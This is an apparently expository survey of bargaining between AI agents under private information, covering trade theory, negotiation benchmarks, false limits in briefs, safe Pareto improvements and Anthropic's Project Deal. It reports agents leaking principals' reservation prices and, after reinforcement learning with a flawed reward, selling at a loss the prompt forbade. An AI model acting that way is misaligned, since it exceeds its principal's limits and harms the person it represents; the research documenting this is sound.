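Starting the integral at 1/4 instead of 0 gives 9/64, which is about 84% of 1/6. The agents miss 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the surplus, because the deals they miss are the least valuable.

This game has other equilibria. In one, both sides treat 1/2 as the only acceptable price and realise 75% of the surplus. In another, every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks 1, so they never trade. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which people captured a large part of the surplus and behaved roughly as the linear formulas predict.

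### Why no protocol recovers everything

A cleverer protocol can't remove the loss entirely. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for one buyer and one seller of a single object. They assumed that the two valuations are independent random variables and that each party knows only its own. The theorem also requires that the possible values and costs overlap, so that nobody can be sure in advance whether a trade is worthwhile, and that utility is linear in money. Under these conditions, no protocol can meet all four of these requirements:

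- The agents trade whenever the value exceeds the cost.
- Each agent does best on average by acting on its true valuation, if the other does too.
- No agent that knows its own valuation expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal contributes money.

The example with values between 0 and 1 shows why. Under a fully efficient protocol, a buyer with a value of 0.50 trades half the time. A buyer with a value of 0.51 could pretend to have a value of 0.50 and gain 0.01 more from each trade than a buyer whose value really is 0.50. The protocol has to make honesty at least as rewarding as this pretence. Adding up these advantages from 0 to v gives a buyer with value v an expected gain of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, the seller must also get 1/6 on average. But the surplus averages only 1/6, so somebody else would have to contribute another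 1/6 per pair. Without that money, no protocol can achieve more than 84% of the surplus in this example, and the sealed offers already achieve that.

AI agents might escape the theorem by breaking one of its assumptions, most obviously the assumption that neither side can check the other's valuation. An agent could show its prompt or code to the other side, or to an inspector that both trust. If both agents proved their valuations and then split the surplus equally, a buyer with a value of 60 facing a cost of 40 would pay 50 and gain 10, whereas it gained nothing with sealed offers. A buyer with a value of 100 would pay 70 instead of 63.3, so it would rather not prove its value. But if buyers with low values prove them, the seller can infer that any buyer that stays silent probably has a high one. Inspection also proves only what the brief contains, and a principal can write a false limit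 into it beforehand.

Companies could also commit their agents to a protocol before they know what each deal is worth. Suppose two companies expect to trade thousands of times, and each pays an advance fee of 1/12 per potential deal. The fees add up to the missing 1/6, so the protocol can be efficient. Each company gains 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12, or 0.083, per potential deal, compared with 0.070 under sealed offers. This works only if neither company can withdraw its agent from individual deals that look unpromising.

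*Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops the assumption of linear utility and shows that efficient trade is then sometimes possible, even when agents' utilities depend strongly on their private information. Training could also produce agents that report their limits honestly even when they would gain by lying. Two such agents would find every worthwhile deal, but an honest agent that meets a dishonest one is likely to get poor terms for its principal.

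### Private deadlines

An agent's deadline can matter even more than its reservation price. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) studied software agents that divide a surplus, can make and accept offers at any moment, and have firm deadlines that the other side doesn't know. Sequential equilibrium, like the perfect Bayesian equilibrium in Liang and Xu's benchmark, requires each agent to update its beliefs sensibly. In the only sequential equilibrium outcome, both agents wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent that has run out of time concedes the whole surplus.

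To see why the agents can't compromise, suppose the surplus is 60, each deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 100 hours, and neither agent loses anything by waiting until its deadline. An agent whose deadline is in d hours has a d/100 chance of outlasting the other. The seller's agent considers offering an even split of 30 each at the start.

1. The seller's agent prefers a certain 30 to waiting only if its deadline is less than 50 hours away.
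2. The buyer's agent can work this out, so it treats the offer as evidence of a deadline within 50 hours. It accepts only if its own chance of outlasting the seller's agent is below one half, which means that its own deadline is less than 25 hours away.
3. The seller's agent knows that only a buyer's agent with a deadline within 25 hours would accept. If its own deadline is 30 hours away, it would outlast any such opponent and get all 60. It should therefore offer the split only if its deadline is less than 12.5 hours away.
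4. The buyer's agent now accepts only if its own deadline is less than 6.25 hours away, and so on.

The limits shrink towards zero, so no agent with time left can make a compromise offer that the other should accept. Any other split unravels in the same way, only faster. Sandholm and Vulkan explain that an offer reveals too much weakness for the recipient to accept it, and that if the recipient does accept, the agent that offered learns it should have waited.

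In the running example, the price is 100 if the buyer's deadline comes first and 40 if the seller's does. According to Sandholm and Vulkan, an agent's payoff in most cases doesn't depend on its discount factor or its attitude to risk. A small cost of delay doesn't stop the unravelling in the example, because each step concerns earlier deadlines and waiting for them costs less. A buyer that is far more patient than the seller would get two thirds of the surplus or more in the alternating-offers model, but here it gets nothing if its deadline comes an hour before the seller's.

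Sandholm and Vulkan also describe a protocol that leads to the same outcome in dominant strategies, meaning that each agent's best choice doesn't depend on what the other does. A mediator asks both agents for their deadlines and, when the earlier one arrives, gives the whole surplus to the agent with the later deadline. An agent would gain nothing by claiming a later deadline than its real one, because any additional wins would come after the deal had become worthless to it. The agents wouldn't need to monitor each other, but they would still have to wait until the earlier deadline.

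The result is hard to reconcile with how language models behave, since Liang and Xu's agents settled long before their ten-round limit even when the prompt gave them no reason to hurry. An agent coded to wait might do very well against them. The main tests of hidden objectives in 2026 hid prices or urgency but gave both sides the same maximum number of rounds, so we can't learn from them what happens when deadlines are private.

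### Training a model to bargain with a hidden limit

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over consumer goods, using real listings from Craigslist and Amazon. Each agent knew its own reservation price and could look up past market prices. In about a third of the scenarios, the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's value, so the right result was no deal. Agents made binding offers through a separate command, which distinguished those offers from prices merely mentioned in messages.

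Five models from 2025 bargained as both buyer and seller, against each other and themselves, in 15,000 negotiations. When a worthwhile deal existed, they reached agreement in 86% to 98% of cases, depending on model and role. OpenAI's o3 got the largest share of the surplus, 47% as a buyer and 77% as a seller, and also agreed most often. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then made large concessions. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, and had the smallest share (24%) and the lowest agreement rate. In this test, therefore, hiding how much one would pay didn't have to mean fewer deals. The high agreement rates are consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's result, because the agents could exchange many offers, had useful information about prices, and did not necessarily play an equilibrium.

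In negotiations where no worthwhile deal existed, o3's pressure as a buyer also led GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss 11.5% of the time.

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of another model bargaining with itself. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, they bargained against GPT-4.1 and received a reward after each negotiation. The table shows some of the results against GPT-4.1.

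| Stage | 8B buyer's share of the surplus when it agreed | 14B seller's agreement rate | 8B seller's rate of deals when no worthwhile deal existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% | 97.3% | 4.0% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 99.0% | 4.0% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, and reinforcement learning largely reversed this. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reward, which combined the agent's share of the surplus with points for valid commands and consistent offers. The surplus part was 0 both for no deal and for a deal at a loss. A seller with a cost of 40 who sold at 35 therefore scored the same on that part as one who walked away, even though the prompt strictly forbade the sale. Against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training, the 8B seller's rate of loss-making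 deals rose to 6.5%, above its starting rate.

This explains the loss-making deals well but the smaller shares less well. Multiplying the share by the agreement rate gives the average share over all negotiations where a worthwhile deal was possible. For the 14B seller, this average rose from at most 34% after imitation to about 40% after reinforcement learning, so its principal gained from closing more deals. For the 8B buyer, it fell from about 28% to at most 20%, although the reward included this share. The other parts of the reward or the training process may have caused the drop. Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals beyond the reservation price, but they haven't tested it.

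### Guessing the other side's objective

An agent that can't see the other side's objective can try to infer it from offers and messages. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, which measures how well language models do this. The opponent is a program with a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. A language model puts the program's moves into words but can't change them. After each round, the tested agent states what it believes the opponent's price, urgency and stance are, and the researchers compare its answers with the actual values.

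Thirteen models each played 1,800 negotiations. All except the older GPT-4o-mini reached agreement in over 93% of the cases where a worthwhile deal existed, but their average share of the surplus ranged from 52% to 69%. More accurate beliefs about the opponent did not reliably lead to better deals. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but a middling share of 60%. The frontier models' beliefs did not improve over ten rounds, mostly because the models misjudged the opponent's stance.

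Zhang and colleagues then gave the agents extra information and compared their results with those of a nearly optimal strategy computed for this opponent. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign closed only 1% of the gap. When it was told the opponent's actual reservation price, urgency and stance, it did better than the nearly optimal strategy. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, still had 98% of the gap left when given the same facts.

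All 13 models got a smaller share, by 1 to 6 percentage points, when the tone of the opponent's messages gave honest clues to its stance than when it gave none. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents conceding too much to friendly opponents and reacting badly to pressure. The opponent followed a fixed formula and did not try to infer the agent's limit, so the test covers only half of the problem two real agents would face.

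### The price of revealing a limit

If a known reservation price is so useful to an opponent, an agent should avoid revealing its own. Liu measured the effect of revealing it in SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the benchmark that includes Ethan's hospital bill. A hand-coded agent that negotiated carefully scored 0.70 on average, where 0 is a deal at the principal's limit and 1 is the best possible deal. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the score fell to 0.00. If Ethan's best possible settlement were $2,000, a score of 0.70 would mean paying $2,480, and adding the sentence would raise the payment to his limit of $3,600.

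The drop to zero follows from the design, because Liu programmed the opponent to offer exactly the stated limit and hold to it. The same sentence lowered the scores of two small language models by 0.30 and 0.32, counting only cases where they reached a deal both with and without the sentence and had not revealed the limit on their own. Their scores had less room to fall because they bargained less well to begin with. Liu describes the opponent as harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical loss.

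The 17 models in the benchmark revealed the limit unprompted in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. All but one revealed it more often than they accepted a deal beyond it. For example, an agent negotiating a refund from an internet provider said its client would settle for $165. It then threatened a formal complaint unless the two sides agreed on at least $145, and the provider paid $145.

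Developers can train agents to reveal less. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues had a second model read each of the agent's replies and try to reconstruct the principal's private information, which it could not see. The agent's reward was its task progress score minus half its leakage score. The leakage score gave more weight to more damaging facts.

| Model | Leakage before and after training | Task score before and after training |
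|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% → 19.0% | 52.5% → 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% → 5.6% | 58.1% → 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% → 13.0% | 51.5% → 62.5% |

Without special training, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3%. A prompt that asked for loyalty reduced Llama's leakage to 19.3% but barely changed the other two. The Qwen and Llama models kept most of their improvement against a different opponent. The agents did not seem to protect secrets by lying. Huang and colleagues found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of the replies they checked, at similar rates before and after training. But another language model judged the task score from single replies, so the experiment does not show that the principals would have got better prices.

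An agent can also reveal its limit without stating it. In the sealed-offer equilibrium, a bid of 75 can only come from a buyer whose value is 100. Revealing the limit does no harm in that case because the talks end at once. But an agent that raises its offers by a predictable formula over many rounds gives the other side time to work out where it will stop. Liu's benchmark does not count this kind of leakage.

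An agent can also lose by keeping everything secret. Suppose again that delivery a week earlier is worth 6 to the buyer and costs the seller 2, but the seller doesn't know that the buyer cares. If the buyer's agent says nothing, they settle at 70 with normal delivery. If it says it would pay 4 more for the earlier date, they can settle at 74 and each gain 2. Even if it revealed the full 6 and the seller charged all of it, the buyer would be no worse off than with normal delivery at 70. But if the agent revealed the buyer's maximum price of 100, the buyer could lose its entire gain of 30.

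An agent can also help itself by proving that it has a good alternative or by showing evidence for a claim. Liu's opponent offers better terms once an agent shows relevant evidence, such as a receipt dated within the return period. Huang and colleagues therefore separate the information an agent needs to share for its task from the information an opponent could exploit. A principal can do the same in a brief by listing what the agent may disclose.

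## Giving an agent an objective other than one's own

A principal who fears that its agent will reveal the real limit can give the agent a false one. Suppose the two agents in the running example can read each other's briefs and always agree on the price halfway between the stated limits. If the seller states a cost of 60 instead of 40 in its brief, the price rises from 70 to 80, and the seller's real gain rises from 30 to 40.

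The terms of a deal depend on what the agents want, and each principal decides what its own agent wants. A principal may therefore do better by giving its agent an objective that differs from the principal's own, which economists call strategic delegation. Liang and Xu found that some principals gained this way by misstating their patience. The gain isn't certain, because the 80 in the example holds only if the buyer's brief stays honest.

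### A game between the principals

Suppose each principal can state its true limit or exaggerate it by 20 or 40. The table shows the buyer's real gain, then the seller's.

| | Seller states 40 | Seller states 60 | Seller states 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer states 100 | 30, 30 | 20, 40 | 10, 50 |
| Buyer states 80 | 40, 20 | 30, 30 | 20, 40 |
| Buyer states 60 | 50, 10 | 40, 20 | 0, 0 (no deal) |

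Exaggerating by 20 earns a principal 10 more than telling the truth, whatever the other principal does. If both exaggerate by 20, the lies cancel out and the price is 70 again. But each would then gain another 10 by exaggerating by 40, and if both do that, their agents find no acceptable price.

Without the honest briefs, this is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In one equilibrium, the seller exaggerates by 40, the buyer exaggerates by 20 and the price is 80. In another, they swap roles and the price is 60. In a third, each principal exaggerates by 40 with probability 1/3 and by 20 otherwise, so one negotiation in nine fails and each side gains 26.7 on average, less than if both had been honest.

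If the principals can state any limit, the seller's best reply to a buyer's stated value of 85 is to state a cost of 85. Every price from 40 to 100 is then an equilibrium outcome, and so is failure to agree, as in Nash's demand game.

### Committing first

A principal can escape this symmetry by committing before the other one does. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960, and describes an agent with an irreversible instruction as one way to commit. Salespeople, lawyers and sports agents can serve as such agents. In the running example, the seller's principal could publish a stated cost of 99 that it can't change. The buyer's principal would then do best to state 99 as well and gain 1.

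This works only if the buyer sees the instruction in time and believes the seller can't withdraw it. If the seller's agent can ask for a lower limit when talks stall, the buyer's agent should let them stall.

Committing first is also difficult when both sides can act within seconds. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if the other turns out to have committed already. But an AI may refuse to promise this, because its opponent could exploit the promise by demanding more.

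### Lying about the utility curve

Lies about a utility function can have a much simpler result than lies about a limit. In *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, Crawford and Varian (1979) studied parties that misreport their utilities when Nash's solution determines the deal. Suppose the parties divide one good, everyone knows that they get nothing without a deal, and each party can lie only about the shape of its utility curve. The reported curve may be straight or bend downwards, so nobody can claim to enjoy risk.

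For example, let the buyer report a utility of gᵃ for a gain of g, and the seller a utility of (60 − g)ᵇ, with a and b above 0 and at most 1. Nash's solution then gives the buyer

g = 60 × a / (a + b).

The buyer's gain rises with a, whatever b is. The buyer should therefore report a = 1, which is a straight-line utility, even if its real utility is a square root. The seller should likewise report b = 1, so both gain 30 and the price is 70. If the buyer had honestly reported a square-root utility and the seller a straight line, the price would have been 80. A programmer who knows that Nash's solution will set the price should therefore leave the principal's caution out of the agent's payoff formula.

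Unlike an exaggerated limit, a false curve can't make a deal impossible, and a party can straighten its reported curve no further than a straight line. If the rule considered only fixed prices and also accepted a utility of g², the buyer could report that and gain 40 against a linear seller. The seller would then have reason to do the same.

In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) extended the analysis to several goods. Suppose two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. Each unit of A is worth 4 points to the first agent and 3 to the second, and each unit of B is worth 1 point to both. With honest reports, Nash's solution gives the first agent 66.7 units of A and the second agent everything else. The second agent scores 200 points, the same as it would get from an equal split of both goods. If its principal claims that each unit of A is worth almost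 4 points to it, the agent's score, counted at its true values, rises to about 212.

Sobel found that certain market outcomes are equilibria of this reporting game for a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. These outcomes arise when each agent starts with half of every good and the two trade at an exchange rate that balances supply and demand, with neither able to request more of a good than exists. In the example, any rate from 3 to 4 units of B per unit of A balances supply and demand.

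| Units of B per unit of A | First agent's units of A | First agent's real score | Second agent's real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7 | 267 | 200 |
| 3.5 | 64.3 | 257 | 207 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 250 | 212.5 |

The principals can reach the middle row by both reporting that A is worth 3.5 times as much as B. Nash's solution then gives each agent half of the reported value. Many divisions do this, and a tie-breaking rule selects the one in the middle row. Every row is efficient, and neither agent does worse than under an equal split, even though the principals lie. But the lies do not lead to a single exchange rate between the goods, whereas with one good they led to a single division.

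### Visible and hidden instructions

A false limit can influence the other side's agent only if that agent knows about it. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when principals hire agents under contracts that everyone can see, every efficient outcome of the original game can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with agents.

In the running example, suppose the seller's agent earns a fee only if the price is at least 85, and the buyer's agent only if it is at most 85. Any other price leaves one of them unpaid, so they agree on 85. If both contracts used 60 instead, the agents would just as certainly agree on 60. The agents' objectives then determine the price, but the theory doesn't predict which pair of contracts the principals will choose.

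Instructions are much weaker when the other side can't see them. Suppose the seller's real cost is 40 but its agent believes the cost is 60, and the buyer's agent, which can't see the seller's brief, makes a final offer of 55. The seller's agent refuses, and the seller misses a gain of 15. A capable agent that knew the real cost could still have held out for more earlier in the talks, but it would have accepted the final offer.

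Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that contracts the other side can't see have no value as commitments if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. He added that these conditions typically fail. When they do, terms that a principal writes only to motivate its agent or to share risk may also commit the agent in its dealings with others. For example, a salesperson who earns commission only on prices above 75 will hold out for more than 75, and buyers who know that such commissions are common in the trade can expect this without seeing the contract.

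A hand-coded program has no preferences about income or leisure, so a hidden instruction to it should have little value as a commitment. A language model, however, has habits of its own. In tests by Bergemann and colleagues, for example, o3 opened with high prices as a seller. A buyer that knows it faces o3 can expect high opening prices without reading the prompt, so publicly choosing a model might commit a principal even though a hidden prompt can't.

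Principals may also revise visible instructions before the talks begin. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines this for two competing firms whose owners write contracts for their managers. The contracts keep their strategic value if the owners can renegotiate them before they become common knowledge, but many more equilibria become possible, including one that gives the firms the highest possible joint profit.

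### Can the other side check an AI agent's objective?

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* suggests that computer systems could become much better at making their internal workings understandable to other agents. How well this works depends on what there is inside a system to inspect.

A principal can easily show its agent's prompt to the other side, but this doesn't prove that the agent runs on that prompt, that no other instructions follow it, or that the principal won't replace it during the talks. A marketplace that runs both agents on its own computers could certify all this to principals who trust it.

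A trusted inspector could confirm which model an agent uses by checking its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But nobody can read a reservation price directly from billions of weights. The other side would have to test the model in practice negotiations, which would also let that side rehearse and look for the model's weaknesses.

Source code is the easiest to check if the whole agent is hand-coded. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain where anyone can inspect it, can also make a limit hard to withdraw. But if the code calls a language model to choose the agent's offers, reading the code reveals little about what the agent will offer.

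Even perfect inspection of an agent's prompt can't show that a limit stated in it is false. A marketplace that certifies prompts would therefore make false limits more profitable, unless it also checked the limits against evidence such as invoices.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Visible instructions can also help both principals. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider principals who trust their agents' judgement but can't predict what the agents will do. In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want the same desert, which contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

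| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia demands, army | Bobbesia refrains, army | Bobbesia demands, no army | Bobbesia refrains, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so by default both representatives raise one. If both also demand the desert, they fight a war and each country loses 3.

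The two governments can avoid the war by giving their representatives these instructions:

1. Choose only between the two options without an army.
2. If both sides demand the desert, treat the result as worth −3, although it is really worth 1 to each country.
3. Follow these rules only if the other representative has matching instructions. Otherwise, raise an army and demand the desert.

The representatives now face the same numbers as in the top left corner of the table. If Aliceland would have demanded the desert and Bobbesia would have refrained, they do the same without armies, and the payoffs are still 2 and 0. If they would have gone to war, both demand the desert without armies, and each country gets 1. Neither country ever does worse, and neither has to estimate the risk of war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. For example, in the default game's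 symmetric equilibrium, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

A simpler agreement, such as a coin toss for the desert, might not appeal to both sides. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that each player may expect the other to back down, and then no single compromise looks better to both. Players may also claim to expect this when they don't, to get better terms.

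The result assumes two things about the representatives. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels and context can matter in practice. This is a concern for language models, because a model that has to pretend a harmless stand-off is as bad as a war might demand the desert more readily than in a real crisis.

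### The same method applied to a price

Suppose the buyer and the seller let their agents decide whether to exaggerate by 20 or by 40. The principals agree to sign at 70 if both agents choose 40, but the agents must choose as if that outcome meant no deal. The other prices stay the same, and each side gains 30 when the negotiation would otherwise have failed.

The pretence is essential. If the agents considered the real payoffs, exaggerating by 40 would always be better for them, and the price would always be 70. A buyer that would otherwise have paid 60 would lose 10, so the change would no longer be safe.

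Safety can also rule out deals that are better on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which the default payoffs are (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, so each side averages 2. An outcome of (3, 3) is available, but no safe improvement can guarantee it, because the side that would have received 4 would lose 1. Principals who agreed on the odds could choose (3, 3) and do better on average.

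Payments between the principals make safe improvements possible in more games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use a game of Chicken in which each player gets -9 in a crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and itself 0, but it would never choose to do this by itself. The players agree in advance what to do after each result, then play the game with tokens, which are choices that have no effect of their own.

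| Result of the token game | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the second row, the second player concedes and the first pays it 3, which changes their payoffs from 8 and 0 to 5 and 3. Every new payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives as before. In experiments with randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe improvements substantially more frequent and larger.

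### Programs that read each other

Oesterheld and Conitzer's principals can't assign probabilities to what their agents will do. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, asked whether principals who can assign these probabilities would also want a safe improvement. Their principals submit programs that can read each other's code.

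In one example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and a third is worth 1 to both. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get 0. This happens if each principal expects the other to give way and so has their assistant insist on their favourite slot.

A renegotiation program reduces this risk. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate, works out what the two would do by default, and looks for a better outcome that both have listed as a replacement. If it finds one, such as the third slot, it plays its part in that outcome; otherwise it follows its default. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a principal never expects to lose by adding this step, provided the principal is certain that other programs won't punish willingness to renegotiate.

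The programs can also offer each other sets of acceptable replacements. Under similar assumptions, each principal is then willing to use a program that guarantees each side at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1 for each side.

In the running example, the guarantee is worth nothing because the efficient prices run from 40 to 100, so the lowest efficient payoff for each side is 0, the same as no deal. If a failed negotiation led to a lawsuit that cost each side 10, the guarantee would save each side that 10. It therefore protects principals from destructive conflict but does little to help them agree on a price.

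The proofs assume that the programs can read each other exactly and that the principals submit them simultaneously. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that each side must also be able to check how the other's program would have responded to different programs. That may be feasible for a page of code but is much harder for a language model. The center also thinks the procedure with sets of replacements needs reworking, because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which gives the other side a reason to bargain harder. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks at safe improvements based on commitments that can be verified afterwards, which may suit agents whose prompts are private but whose actions are recorded.

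### Objections to safe improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that a game can have several safe improvements and that the principals may disagree about which to use. In the price example, the fallback could be 45 or 95 instead of 70. Either is better for both sides than no deal, but the buyer prefers 45 and the seller 95, so they now have to bargain over the fallback. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a principal can still benefit by accepting whichever improvement the other side demands, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. But a buyer that follows this advice may end up with a fallback of 99 and a gain of 1.

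Principals may also demand more if failing to reach a deal does less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a party should join only if its participation doesn't lead the other side to raise its demands. This condition is hard to define. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its opponent takes part, but it might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the opponent would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether the comparison with that 50% demand matters.

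Oesterheld has raised a more basic problem. Both countries do better under the new instructions than if their representatives played the original game, but that doesn't show why a country should choose them over every other instruction. Aliceland, for example, could publicly order its representative to raise an army and demand the desert, and would gain 2 if Bobbesia backed down. It can be an equilibrium for both countries to give matching safe instructions, but each is still tempted to commit first.

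Private information is another obstacle, and it also affects surrogate goals, an earlier form of the idea. A surrogate goal is something an agent is designed to care about so that anyone who threatens the agent will target that goal instead of what its principal values. Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that the parties usually don't know exactly how attractive it is to threaten the surrogate goal or what the principal values. A fallback price has a similar weakness, because signing at 70 is worse than walking away if the service is really worth only 65 to the buyer.

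A marketplace could avoid some of the bargaining over a fallback by setting one in its rules. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends safe improvements to this kind of choice, where a designer compares sets of rules without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach. But the designer would still have to choose between a fallback of 45 and one of 95, and would need to know enough about the users' real limits to be sure that either is safe.

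## What instructions in ordinary language change

Most people who send an agent to bargain will probably tell it something like "I want about $80 for the bike, and be nice about it" rather than write a payoff table for it.

That sentence contains two kinds of instruction. "About $80" gives the agent a number to bargain with, as would a limit, an opening offer or the value of earlier delivery. "Be nice about it" concerns only the agent's manner, which none of the bargaining models so far includes as a variable. If theory is a good guide, only the number should affect the price. Some instructions are hard to classify, though. "Haggle hard" might mean a blunter tone or a lower opening offer, and the agent has to decide which.

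### A week of trading in one office

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real people's belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each, asking what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned each person's answers into a prompt for their agent and gave every agent $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack, without a fixed protocol and without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

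The market ran in four parallel versions, and only one led to real exchanges. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People's instructions were the same in all four, so Anthropic could estimate the model's effect.

The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus rather than Haiku represented the seller, and for $2.45 less when Opus represented the buyer. These differences are substantial given the average price of $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Anthropic warns that the price effects may be overstated if Opus was also better at finding promising trades.

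The models sometimes chose different prices for the same item. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and came down to $35. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. In the $65 deal, the seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's agent countered with $55, and they split the difference. If the seller's agent had opened at $95 and the buyer's agent had still countered with $55, splitting the difference would have made the price $75.

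The buyer of the bike had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent played the part throughout, tipping its hat and wiping away tears. It also announced in its first message that it had up to $100 for the right bike. One deal can't show whether the cowboy act made the seller more generous, but revealing the $100 probably didn't help.

The participants barely noticed which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who were represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, which could easily be chance. People who can't tell a good deal from a poor one will also find it hard to improve their instructions by trial and error.

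### Asking for a tough negotiator

One participant told Claude that he didn't want his coworkers to think of him as a haggler. Another asked his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and mark which participants asked for aggressive bargaining.

| | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points (not significant) | +5.2 percentage points (not significant) |
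| Price when selling | +$2.68 | About +$1, after allowing for asking prices (not significant) |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 | +$0.56 (not significant) |

Before any adjustment, aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more than other people's. But these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews, which accounts for almost all of the difference. The result fits the distinction between numbers and manner, since a higher number in the brief went with a higher sale price, while the instruction to be tough added little. It doesn't prove that the number caused the higher price, because people who ask for more may own better things.

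Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but its evidence on instructions is considerably weaker than its evidence on models. The same bike could be sold by Opus in one market and by Haiku in another, but its owner's instructions never changed, so nobody could compare sales of the same bike under friendly and aggressive instructions. The estimate for buyers is also imprecise. Judging by the reported significance level, the true effect of aggressive instructions could plausibly range from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50. That range includes savings larger than the one from using Opus.

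The market may also have limited how much tough bargaining could achieve. It had more than 500 listed items and 69 agents, so an agent could often reject a lowball offer and deal with another agent instead. Two agents have more scope to bargain hard when they can trade only with each other.

### Ruthless agents in a book swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, which it had not done in the earlier experiment.

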